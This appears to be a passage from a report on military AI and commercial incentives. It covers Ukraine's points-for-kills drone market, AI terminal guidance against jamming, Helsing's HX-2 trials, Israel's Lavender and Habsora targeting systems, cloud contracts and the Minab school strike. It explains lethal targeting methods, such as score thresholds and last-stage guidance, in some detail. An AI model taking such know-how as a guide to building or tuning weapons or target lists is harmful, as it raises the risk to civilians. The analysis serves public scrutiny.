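A supplier with a product that is hard to replace can also hold out longer. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. For most military work, though, the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from buying a competitor's model on looser terms. In the first version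 of the game, both firms would earn more if a law imposed the same limits on each, so even a supplier that cared only about profit would have reason to ask Congress for such a law.

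## Ukraine's market for drones and battlefield data

Ukraine's army is a very different customer from the Pentagon. It has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and its government has set up a market in which combat units order equipment using points they earn by hitting Russian targets. The military need is obvious, and the state, rather than investors, created the strongest incentives.

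### How units earn and spend points

Brave1, a government agency that connects defence companies with the armed forces, devised the scheme, officially called Army of Drones Bonus. To claim points, a unit submits at least two videos of an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes one pair, in which the attack drone filmed a soldier trying to run and a second drone filmed his body. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, reviewers classify thousands of hits a day as "hit" or "destroyed". Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded.

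The government keeps the current values secret, so the table gives the last ones to become public. They come from Digi24's *Ce valorează mai mult pentru un militar ucrainean*, which draws on a Business Insider report from June 2025, and 24 Kanal's *Гейміфікація війни*, which draws on a New York Times report from that autumn.

| Result | Before June 2025 | Last public value |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 6 | 12 |
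| Infantryman wounded | – | 8 |
| Drone pilot killed | – | 25 |
| Drone pilot wounded | – | 15 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | – | 120 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 8 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | 10 |

The figures for vehicles are the least certain. A January 2026 Telegraph article, reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2026), still lists a tank at 40 and a rocket launcher at 50, so either the government raised the values again or the newspaper used an old list.

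In November 2026 the commander of Ukraine's National Guard said its units had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). At about $115 per point, a unit that earned 120 points for killing ten infantrymen would have about $13,800 to spend. It could buy first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera until they explode on the target. In July 2026 UNITED24 (2026), the state's fundraising platform, reported buying 300 jam-resistant FPV drones at 24,500 hryvnias each, roughly $560. At that price, 120 points would buy 24 drones.

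A regiment commander quoted by 24 Kanal said that his side uses at least two attack drones for each Russian infantryman. The ten kills therefore used at least 20 drones, and the reward roughly replaces them. A point may once have bought more drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in June 2025 that killing a three-man drone crew would earn a unit 57 new drones. At the prices used here, the 75 points for killing that crew would buy only about 15, though he may have been counting much cheaper models.

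The unit spends its points on Brave1 Market, a website with more than 1,000 items, and orders directly from the manufacturer. A state purchasing system handles payment and delivery, according to *Through Brave1 Market, military ordered over 500 thousand drones for combat points*. *E-points program sets record* reports that items in stock arrived in eight days on average in June 2026, whereas Shah and Kirchhoff report that most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months just to finalise. In less than a year, more than 400 units ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias (about $770 million), according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

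### What happens when a value changes

Suppose a crew has six drones left for the day and could use all six on a tank or two on each of three infantrymen. Under the old values, the crew would have earned 40 points for the tank and 18 for the three infantrymen together. Under the new values, it would earn 8 for the tank and 36 for the infantrymen, which gives it a reason to switch targets without an order.

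Brovdi made the change in June 2025 because, he said, drone units were not killing infantry fast enough and Russia was building up a surplus of troops at the front. About a week later, a Russian war reporter, Alexander Kharchenko, wrote that the pressure on Russian supply lines had eased and that Ukrainian crews were putting all their effort into finding drone teams. Brovdi dismissed the idea that pilots would ignore vehicles, saying he knew of none who would spot an armoured column and let it pass for lack of a bonus.

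Kharchenko's account is one man's impression, but he had no obvious reason to credit a Ukrainian policy with success. Russian tactics were also changing, however. Brave1's chief executive told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. Some Ukrainian crews would therefore have switched from targeting vehicles to targeting soldiers whatever the reward for each.

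Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports large gains, with 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025 (*Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*) and more than 800,000 by mid-June 2026 (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*). These counts probably overstate the improvement, because units that earn drones by filming their hits will film more of them, and more units have joined the scheme. Independent analysts agree that Russian losses are high. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that Russia could not build up reserves at this rate of loss. He also said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war and that Ukraine most needed to strike further behind the front. Hit counts can therefore be high even if Ukraine neglects those deeper strikes.

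Soldiers told The New York Times, according to 24 Kanal, that chasing points had taken priority over military sense before the reward for infantry went up. They also complained of unfair competition between units, long waits for equipment and hits that earned nothing because nobody had filmed them properly. The rafts that Russian troops used to cross rivers weren't on the list of rewarded targets. The scheme might also disadvantage makers of jammers, because jamming is harder to film than an explosion, though an industry source told Army Technology that there was no systemic bias against them.

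The difference between 8 points for a wound and 12 for a death raises a legal problem. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on soldiers too badly wounded to fight, yet a crew whose first drone disables a soldier could gain four points by sending another to kill him. However, crews also have a strong reason to accept a surrender when they can, because a prisoner, who is useful for exchanges, earns them 120 points.

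Ukraine continues to adjust the rewards. In December 2026 it set the reward for shooting down jet-powered versions of Russia's Shahed attack drone at five times that for the ordinary version, according to Focus' *Уп'ятеро більше мотивації*. This was partly meant to get units to use newer defences such as fast interceptor drones and autonomous gun turrets. By autumn 2025 units could also earn points for destroying targets with AI guidance. If these points are added to the usual ones, the state is rewarding units for adopting AI as well as for hitting targets.

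### Jamming and the last seconds of flight

Jamming gives Ukrainian soldiers a strong reason of their own to want AI guidance. An FPV drone depends on one radio link to carry the pilot's commands and another to return the video. A jammer breaks a link by transmitting enough noise on the same frequencies to drown out the signal.

Whether jamming works depends largely on distance, because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from a Russian vehicle carrying a jammer, and both transmitters are equally powerful. Halfway to the vehicle, the drone receives both signals at the same strength. At 1 kilometre from the vehicle, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the pilot's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times stronger. Better antennas and digital radios delay the failure, but the link is still most likely to fail just before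 impact, when a small steering error makes the drone miss.

Guidance software removes the need for a link during that part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone towards the vehicle, recognises the vehicle on the screen, decides to attack and marks it. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, looks for the closest match in each new camera image and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. If jamming cuts the link 400 metres from the vehicle and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the software steers it without the pilot for the last 20 seconds.

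The pilot can turn the drone away, even after marking the target, until the link fails. If a civilian then walks up to the vehicle, the crew climbs out with their hands raised, or smoke hides the vehicle and the software locks onto something similar nearby, no one can carry out the duty to call off an attack when the facts change. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, though, and the gunners often never see what they are shooting at. A drone that a pilot has aimed at a particular vehicle from 400 metres away may well be more discriminating than a shell.

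The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes this as one of the two most common uses of models trained on its battlefield data. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

| Step | Piloted drone | Guidance in the last stage | Search of an assigned area |
|---|---|---|---|
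| Choosing the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Choosing the target | Person | Person | Software |
| Steering to impact | Person | Software | Software |
| Last chance to stop | Just before impact, if the link holds | When the link fails | When the link fails, or at launch if there is no link |

If such a drone attacks the target it has found, it is an autonomous weapon under the US directive's definition. Jamming is a direct reason for last-stage guidance, but a weaker reason for letting software choose the target, because a pilot could often still choose before the drone reached the jammed zone, and radio jamming doesn't work on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Another reason to let software search for targets is that one person could then send out many drones.

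The same ministry page says that its detection system finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70% figure doesn't measure false alarms, such as when the system identifies a tractor as a tank. An analyst with time to check can catch that mistake, but a drone searching on its own might attack the tractor. Even so, the ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as quickly as possible, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

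### What companies get from the front

A company that brings a product to Ukraine can have soldiers try it against a capable enemy. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes "Test in Ukraine", a programme Brave1 runs for foreign developers. Since April 2026 the ministry has also been able to buy a small quantity of a new weapon under a simplified procedure and give it to chosen units. The units use it in combat, and the army reports on whether it did what the maker promised. A favourable report can lead to larger orders. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, adds that the maker's profit may not exceed 25% of production costs.

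On a drone that costs $400 to make, this cap allows a profit of $100. With such margins, a venture fund will earn 30 times its money only if the company sells enormous numbers of drones or finds other customers who pay more. So a company working in Ukraine also gains a reputation with those customers. Many arms makers advertise that their products have been used in combat in Ukraine, according to the Bloomberg report retold in Trud's *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing*.

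The phrase "proven in battle" could mean that a hundred units chose a drone over its competitors for a year, or that one unit flew it twice. Brave1 Market has much better evidence, since it shows manufacturers how their product ranks, how many missions it has completed and which units use it most. A foreign ministry that sees the phrase in a brochure should ask for those figures and the army's test report. It should also ask when the test took place, because countermeasures can make even the best drones obsolete within a few weeks, according to Army Technology.

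### The terms on which Ukraine shares its data

Ukraine also offers companies a large collection of labelled combat footage, which they can hardly produce themselves. Its Avengers Labs platform contains 5 million frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battlefield information system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

A government resolution of March 2026 sets the terms for access to the footage. Companies train their models on the ministry's platform and may not copy, extract or pass on the footage. Access is non-exclusive and free for Ukrainian companies. Applicants must have no ties to Russia and face no sanctions, and the ministry reviews proposals within 30 days. Foreign defence ministries can get access by treaty or agreement, though Asters notes that transfers abroad remain subject to export control. These rules protect the footage well, but its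 value to a company lies in the trained model, which can recognise a Russian howitzer without further access to the footage.

An agreement signed in August 2026 made Britain the first foreign partner with access to the platform. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may use it and that the data will stay inside Ukraine's system. In return, Britain offers help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Germany had agreed to a similar partnership in April.

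The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* notes that such agreements also serve diplomacy, since Ukraine needs to keep its allies' interest and funding. But they also extend the data's use beyond the war. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* says the first British trial will turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect a military site from "protestors and hostile actors". A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data to support decisions and identify targets.

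The terms of a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, are less clear. It opened in January 2026, runs on Palantir's software and focuses on detecting and intercepting drones. Developers use Palantir's tools for free and are training about 80 models there, including one that decides whether to use a weapon, according to Focus' *От ПВО до deepstrikes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) notes that official statements do not specify the data rights or commercial terms.

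Some Ukrainians object to this arrangement. Valerii Markus, a former chief sergeant, wrote that Ukrainians were "paying with blood" for data that others could turn into money and influence. Palantir replied that its customers own and control their data and that it never uses or keeps the data for its own purposes. Schwarz answered that a company can benefit from data it processes without owning it, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir News* (2026). Even if Palantir keeps none of the data, its engineers learn which functions an army at war needs, and Ukrainian developers get used to its tools. Only the contract could show whether Ukraine gets enough in return.

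### Helsing's HX-2, from trial to order

In 2024 the Munich company Helsing signed a contract to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 attack drones, made with a Ukrainian partner and paid for by Germany. By November 2025 it had delivered about half, and about 40% of those were still in storage, according to a German military presentation that Bloomberg obtained. The two sides were changing the contract to supply the HX-2, a newer drone that Helsing had designed itself and that can reach targets 100 kilometres away.

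Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested Helsing's HX-2 drone at the front. Only a quarter of the drones took off, partly because of mechanical problems with the catapult, according to UNIAN's *Україна призупинила замовлення німецьких дронів HX-2 після проблем на фронті*. RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ відмовляються від німецьких дронів Helsing через критичний недолік* lists three AI functions the drones were supposed to have: mid-flight guidance, terminal guidance and visual target lock. Some of the AI components were missing from the drones tested. People familiar with the matter said that jamming had cut the drones' links to their operators, which is the problem the AI was meant to solve. Germany decided not to order more until Ukraine showed interest.

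Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high rate of failed take-offs, and said nobody had told it about the presentation. It called the documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging and said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*. It said at least six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2. The German defence ministry said that its leadership had not approved the presentation and that such trials exist to let companies try out their systems.

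Helsing's point about early trials was fair, but the company had also said that Ukrainian forces had tested the drone in combat and approved it for the front. Both claims could be accurate, which again shows that "tested in combat" is little evidence of how a test went. UNIAN also mentions a trial in Germany of drones from three companies, in which only the HX-2 hit its target. A buyer who relied on that trial alone would have missed the problems with jamming.

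The HX-2 recovered, and by July 2026 Helsing was producing it in series and Ukrainian soldiers were using it at the front, according to 24 Kanal's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026). *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that Ukrainian demand was growing in October. One reason was that many drones depended on the Starlink satellite network, and speed limits on that network made the HX-2's protected link more attractive, according to 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026), which also reports doubts about whether Helsing can produce enough. In November two German attack drones passed live-fire tests for Germany's own forces, with first deliveries due before the end of the year. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned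 this year* (Höller, 2026) presents the tests as a step forward for Helsing and its competitor Stark.

### Whether the war has become a product test

Applied to Ukraine, Schwarz's argument about venture capital becomes an accusation that companies are using the war to test their products. On this view, companies bring unfinished weapons to the front, soldiers discover the faults at their own risk, and the companies sell the improved version elsewhere. The HX-2 trial fits parts of this description. A crew whose drone fails to leave the catapult has exposed its position for nothing, and conscripts, unlike patients in a medical trial, can't refuse to take part.

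Ukrainian officials answer that rapid testing and buying keep soldiers alive. The points scheme lets units buy ground robots that carry ammunition and evacuate the wounded, and UNITED24 Media's *Brave1 Market Lets Ukrainian Troops Trade Combat Points for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* says this reduces casualties. The claim is plausible even without a count of lives saved, because each trip by a robot means a driver doesn't have to make it. UNITED24's statement that every one of its drones saves a defender's life is fundraising language, since each successful attack on a single soldier uses at least two drones.

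The Ukrainian answer is stronger for weapons meant for this war. Slower testing in a safe place would leave soldiers with older equipment, and no test range fully reproduces Russian jamming. Ukraine's testing also let the customer refuse. The 14th Regiment found faults, and new orders stopped despite the company's objections. Such a test would be much worse if the seller ran it and kept the results to itself.

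Schwarz's charge is more convincing when applied to what happens afterwards. A drone's successes at the front appear in advertising, while its failures stay mostly secret. Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously because the information was classified. Foreign buyers may therefore pay for a reputation that they can't check. The soldiers who took the risks also have little claim on the proceeds. Ukraine has begun to address this with rules approved in June 2026, under which soldiers who invent a technology receive at least 25% of the income from paid licences, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Військові-винахідники отримуватимуть 25% від вартості ліцензій на свої розробки*. The rules give nothing to soldiers who haven't invented anything, such as a driver whose patrol appears in the training footage.

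### How far profit explains the case

In Ukraine the state sets the points and limits profit on new products, and soldiers choose what to buy. In Russia the government controls most of the arms industry, and there is no large venture capital sector for weapons. Kofman nevertheless puts the two armies' drone capabilities near the front at "relative parity", which investors' returns alone can't explain.

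The points scheme also shows that incentives can distort targeting without any private gain. The crews that chased points wanted drones for their units, and officials had set the point values that skewed their choice of targets. A state that nationalised all its arms companies could make the same mistake.

Profit explains more about how the technology spreads. Ukraine's need explains a drone that can follow a tank through jamming, but not a sensor that watches for protesters at a British base. When the war ends, units will stop earning points, and companies that expanded their factories to supply them will need new customers. These companies will still have their trained models and their claim to have been proven in battle, and those with venture investors will face pressure to keep growing.

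## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

The Israeli army reportedly built its own software for finding targets in Gaza, while American companies supplied the army with storage, computing power and general-purpose AI. This makes Gaza a good test of whether commercial incentives explain the adoption of military AI, because the targeting programs had no seller to promote them.

The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240. Most public knowledge of the software comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

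### Habsora and the shortage of targets

Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other structures to attack. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Euronews, the army developed it from hundreds of algorithms that analyse material such as intercepted communications and satellite images. It produces coordinates for possible targets such as rockets and tunnels. Officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* said it also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants, including junior ones.

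The military has confirmed that it uses Habsora and has praised its speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In 2019 it set up a Targets Administrative Division with hundreds of staff, and during the May 2021 war the division's AI produced 100 new targets a day.

The Israeli army had a practical reason to want systems that generate targets. In the 2014 and 2021 wars in Gaza, its aircraft struck 100 to 200 targets a day, and officers who served then said the army ran out of targets of military value within weeks. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

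Software can't account for all of that increase. About half of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days were "power targets", such as tower blocks, banks and government offices. The military said Hamas used these buildings, while intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that such strikes were mainly meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. In either case, commanders had decided to attack this kind of building.

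One member of the division compared it to a factory and said staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. A person reviewed each target before an attack, but another officer said the review did not need to take long.

### How Lavender scores people

Lavender marks people rather than buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) draws on testimony from six intelligence officers who said they had first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war. They said the program used data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100. The score rated how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group.

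Lavender learned from data which characteristics known militants shared, then searched for them in everyone else. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a "target machine" of this kind in a 2021 book, without naming Lavender. His examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. But civilians also replace lost phones and flee their homes during a war.

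The choice of training data could add errors. A source who worked with the data science team said the team had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in that data. A program that learns from a rescue worker's calls will tend to give high scores to other people with similar calling patterns, including rescue workers.

Officers chose a threshold, and anyone Lavender scored above it became a potential target. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

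One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian deaths. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, rather than judging each strike individually. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where they found him easier to locate.

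The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. In a written reply to The Guardian, it said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the software "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that the military assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm for each one.

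The denial that any such prediction takes place is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides. He described software that learned from lists of known militants, rated other people by how closely they resembled those militants, and helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

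There is good evidence that the army had a scoring program, but the evidence for how officers used it in late 2023 is mostly testimony. The witnesses differ on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that the army approved the automatic use of the lists only after about two weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

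### What the reported figures imply

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked did not belong to an armed group, it marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, similarly concludes that the program may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths.

The figure is also rough because the error rate comes from a sample. If staff checked 400 people and found 40 mistakes, the true rate could, by chance alone, be between about 7% and 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The rate may also have been higher when the list was longest. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, the other 7,000 people on the list would have been members of Islamic Jihad or people wrongly marked.

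The reported check would have caught few of these mistakes. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the officer would have heard a woman's voice and rejected the target, but the officer would have approved the strike on hearing the militant's brother. One officer said that phones passed to sons, brothers or other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

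An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If each name took two hours, 100 analysts would need more than four months to check the same list. The army could have attacked fewer people or trained more analysts, but the sources say it shortened the check. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, because the officers' superiors had also told them to rely on the program.

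Some of the officers defended this. One said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort a soldier's judgement, but it may also have affected the people who set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, since they were living through the same weeks.

### How a lower threshold adds targets and errors

Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 2,000 of whom are militants, and a program like Lavender scores them all. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as officers lower the score threshold.

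| Lowest score that makes someone a target | People marked | Militants | Others | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 30% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 58% |

At a threshold of 90, the program marks people with many suspicious characteristics, most of whom are militants, but at 70 a few such characteristics are enough. There are 49 other residents for every militant, so even if only a small share of them score between 70 and 79, they greatly outnumber the militants in that range. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 2,000 people, 1,700 of whom are not militants.

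Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 helps commanders by letting the program find 1,700 of the 2,000 militants instead of 900. But they may not notice the drop in accuracy if they still rely on a test done before the change. The 90% accuracy that staff reportedly measured for Lavender applied only to the threshold in use at the time.

One senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting at his team to bring more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

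### Cloud contracts and the companies' terms

None of these accounts names a company as the builder of Habsora or Lavender. Palantir, which announced a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in 2024, says the Israeli systems predate the partnership and are independent of its technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

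The Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and process intercepted communications, which staff could then cross-check with the army's own targeting systems, according to an Associated Press investigation described by Fortune. A mistranslated phone call could therefore affect a targeting decision even though Microsoft had no part in the targeting software. The AP also found that the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the October attack. The timing suggests that the war drove the increase.

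Google and Amazon sell cloud services to Israel under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion. TRT World's *Project Nimbus* reports that Israel named "the defence establishment" among the users when it announced the project. But Google said, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the work was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services. The head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, however, said that Nimbus had made extraordinary things happen in combat, though he gave no verifiable details.

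A former Google employee gave a more specific example in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Kıbrıs Manşet's *Eski çalışanı, Google'ı İsrailli bir şirkete destek vererek yapay zeka ilkelerinin ihlaliyle*, someone using an Israeli military email address contacted Google's support staff in July 2024. The sender wanted Google's Gemini model to recognise drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more accurately in aerial footage. Google said it had sent a standard reply to a general question and that the account used very little AI. The reply was minor assistance, but if the complaint is accurate, the request shows a customer trying a general-purpose product for military image analysis.

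IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* reports that, according to leaked files, the military uploaded the photographs in early 2024 to analyse them with Amazon's facial recognition service. The files do not establish that the service led to any particular arrest. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what its customers do on its cloud.

Leaked documents described by The Wire show that the Nimbus contract also forbids the two companies to cut Israel off, even if Israel violates their terms of service. A company that broke this rule would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The lawful-use clause that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic stops a supplier from adding its own limits, whereas the Nimbus suppliers have published limits but have reportedly given up their main means of enforcing them.

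In December 2023, 1,700 Amazon employees petitioned their chief executive to end all contracts with the Israeli military. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* reports that Google, citing disruptive behaviour, fired more than 50 people who had protested against Nimbus. Neither company left the project. When staff protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, it only had to let a contract expire. Suspending Israel's access to Nimbus would probably have meant paying penalties.

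### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

Microsoft was not part of Nimbus and had more freedom to act. It sold software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the defence ministry on ordinary commercial terms. These terms require human oversight and forbid using the services for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls a day. According to The Decoder, intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

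Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the services because of mass surveillance and did not say that anyone had used its products to choose targets.

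The investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and never opened the customer's files. This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves Microsoft dependent on outsiders to discover some breaches. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not obtain. Employees had also pressed the company to act, and The New Arab reports that about a dozen were fired or arrested after protests.

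Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and created a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It still sells other services to the ministry.

The investigation also raised the question of whether some employees in Israel had been open with headquarters. It examined their conflicting loyalties to the company and the military, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. They may have helped the unit out of patriotism, regardless of the contracts' value to Microsoft.

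The withdrawal probably did not end the surveillance. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reports that Israel has already moved some defence systems to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry is expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. The customer could turn to a competitor, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

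### Commanders' demands and commercial pressure

Commercial rivalry influenced the suppliers. Engadget reports that soon after the October attack, a Google employee passed on the defence ministry's requests for more access to the company's AI and warned that the ministry might turn to Amazon instead. Competition made it easier for the military to get services on loose terms and to replace the ones Microsoft withdrew.

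The demand for more targets came from the army. Commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing, regardless of rank, as a target for assassination, which required tens of thousands of names. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he or his superiors earned money from additional targets, and unlike Ukrainian drone crews, they did not earn equipment either.

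The order of events also supports this explanation. The army set up its target division in 2019. It first used a program for scoring people in May 2021, a month after Israel announced Nimbus and two years before Amazon opened data centres in the country. The army therefore wanted automated targeting, and had some of it working, before the Nimbus services could have made much difference. Commercial cloud services may still have let it store and search far more surveillance data than it could have handled alone. How much they added to the number of strikes is unknown.

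Gaza is therefore strong evidence that private profit is not the main cause of hasty, lightly checked targeting. An army under pressure for results can build its own software and still produce long target lists that get only brief checks. Profit remains a good explanation for the weak restrictions on the cloud services, and it may matter more where companies sell the targeting software itself, as Palantir does with Maven.

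Schwarz's wider objection, that armies treat war as an engineering problem, applies to Gaza better than her argument about investors does. In his book, the commander of Unit 8200 described human analysts as a "bottleneck" in producing targets. He could have taken this way of thinking from the technology industry, but the industry could also have taken it from his unit, since it employs many people who trained there.

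According to the officers, the army later stopped generating so many junior targets, partly because of American pressure. One said the main reason was to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

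## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake can be traced to an old database entry. The fullest account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

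### The site and its record

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Just Security adds that the watchtowers came down, that the walls were blue and pink, and that the school had been visible online for years. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) found that some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Neither the land's former use nor the presence of officers' children made the building a military objective.

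The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the American database of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an office responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the office responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the agency itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. Nobody corrected the entry, and in 2026 it still described the site as a Guard facility.

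At least one analyst had noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but the database never changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a system from the 1980s that staff still update largely by hand. Its automated replacement is years late.

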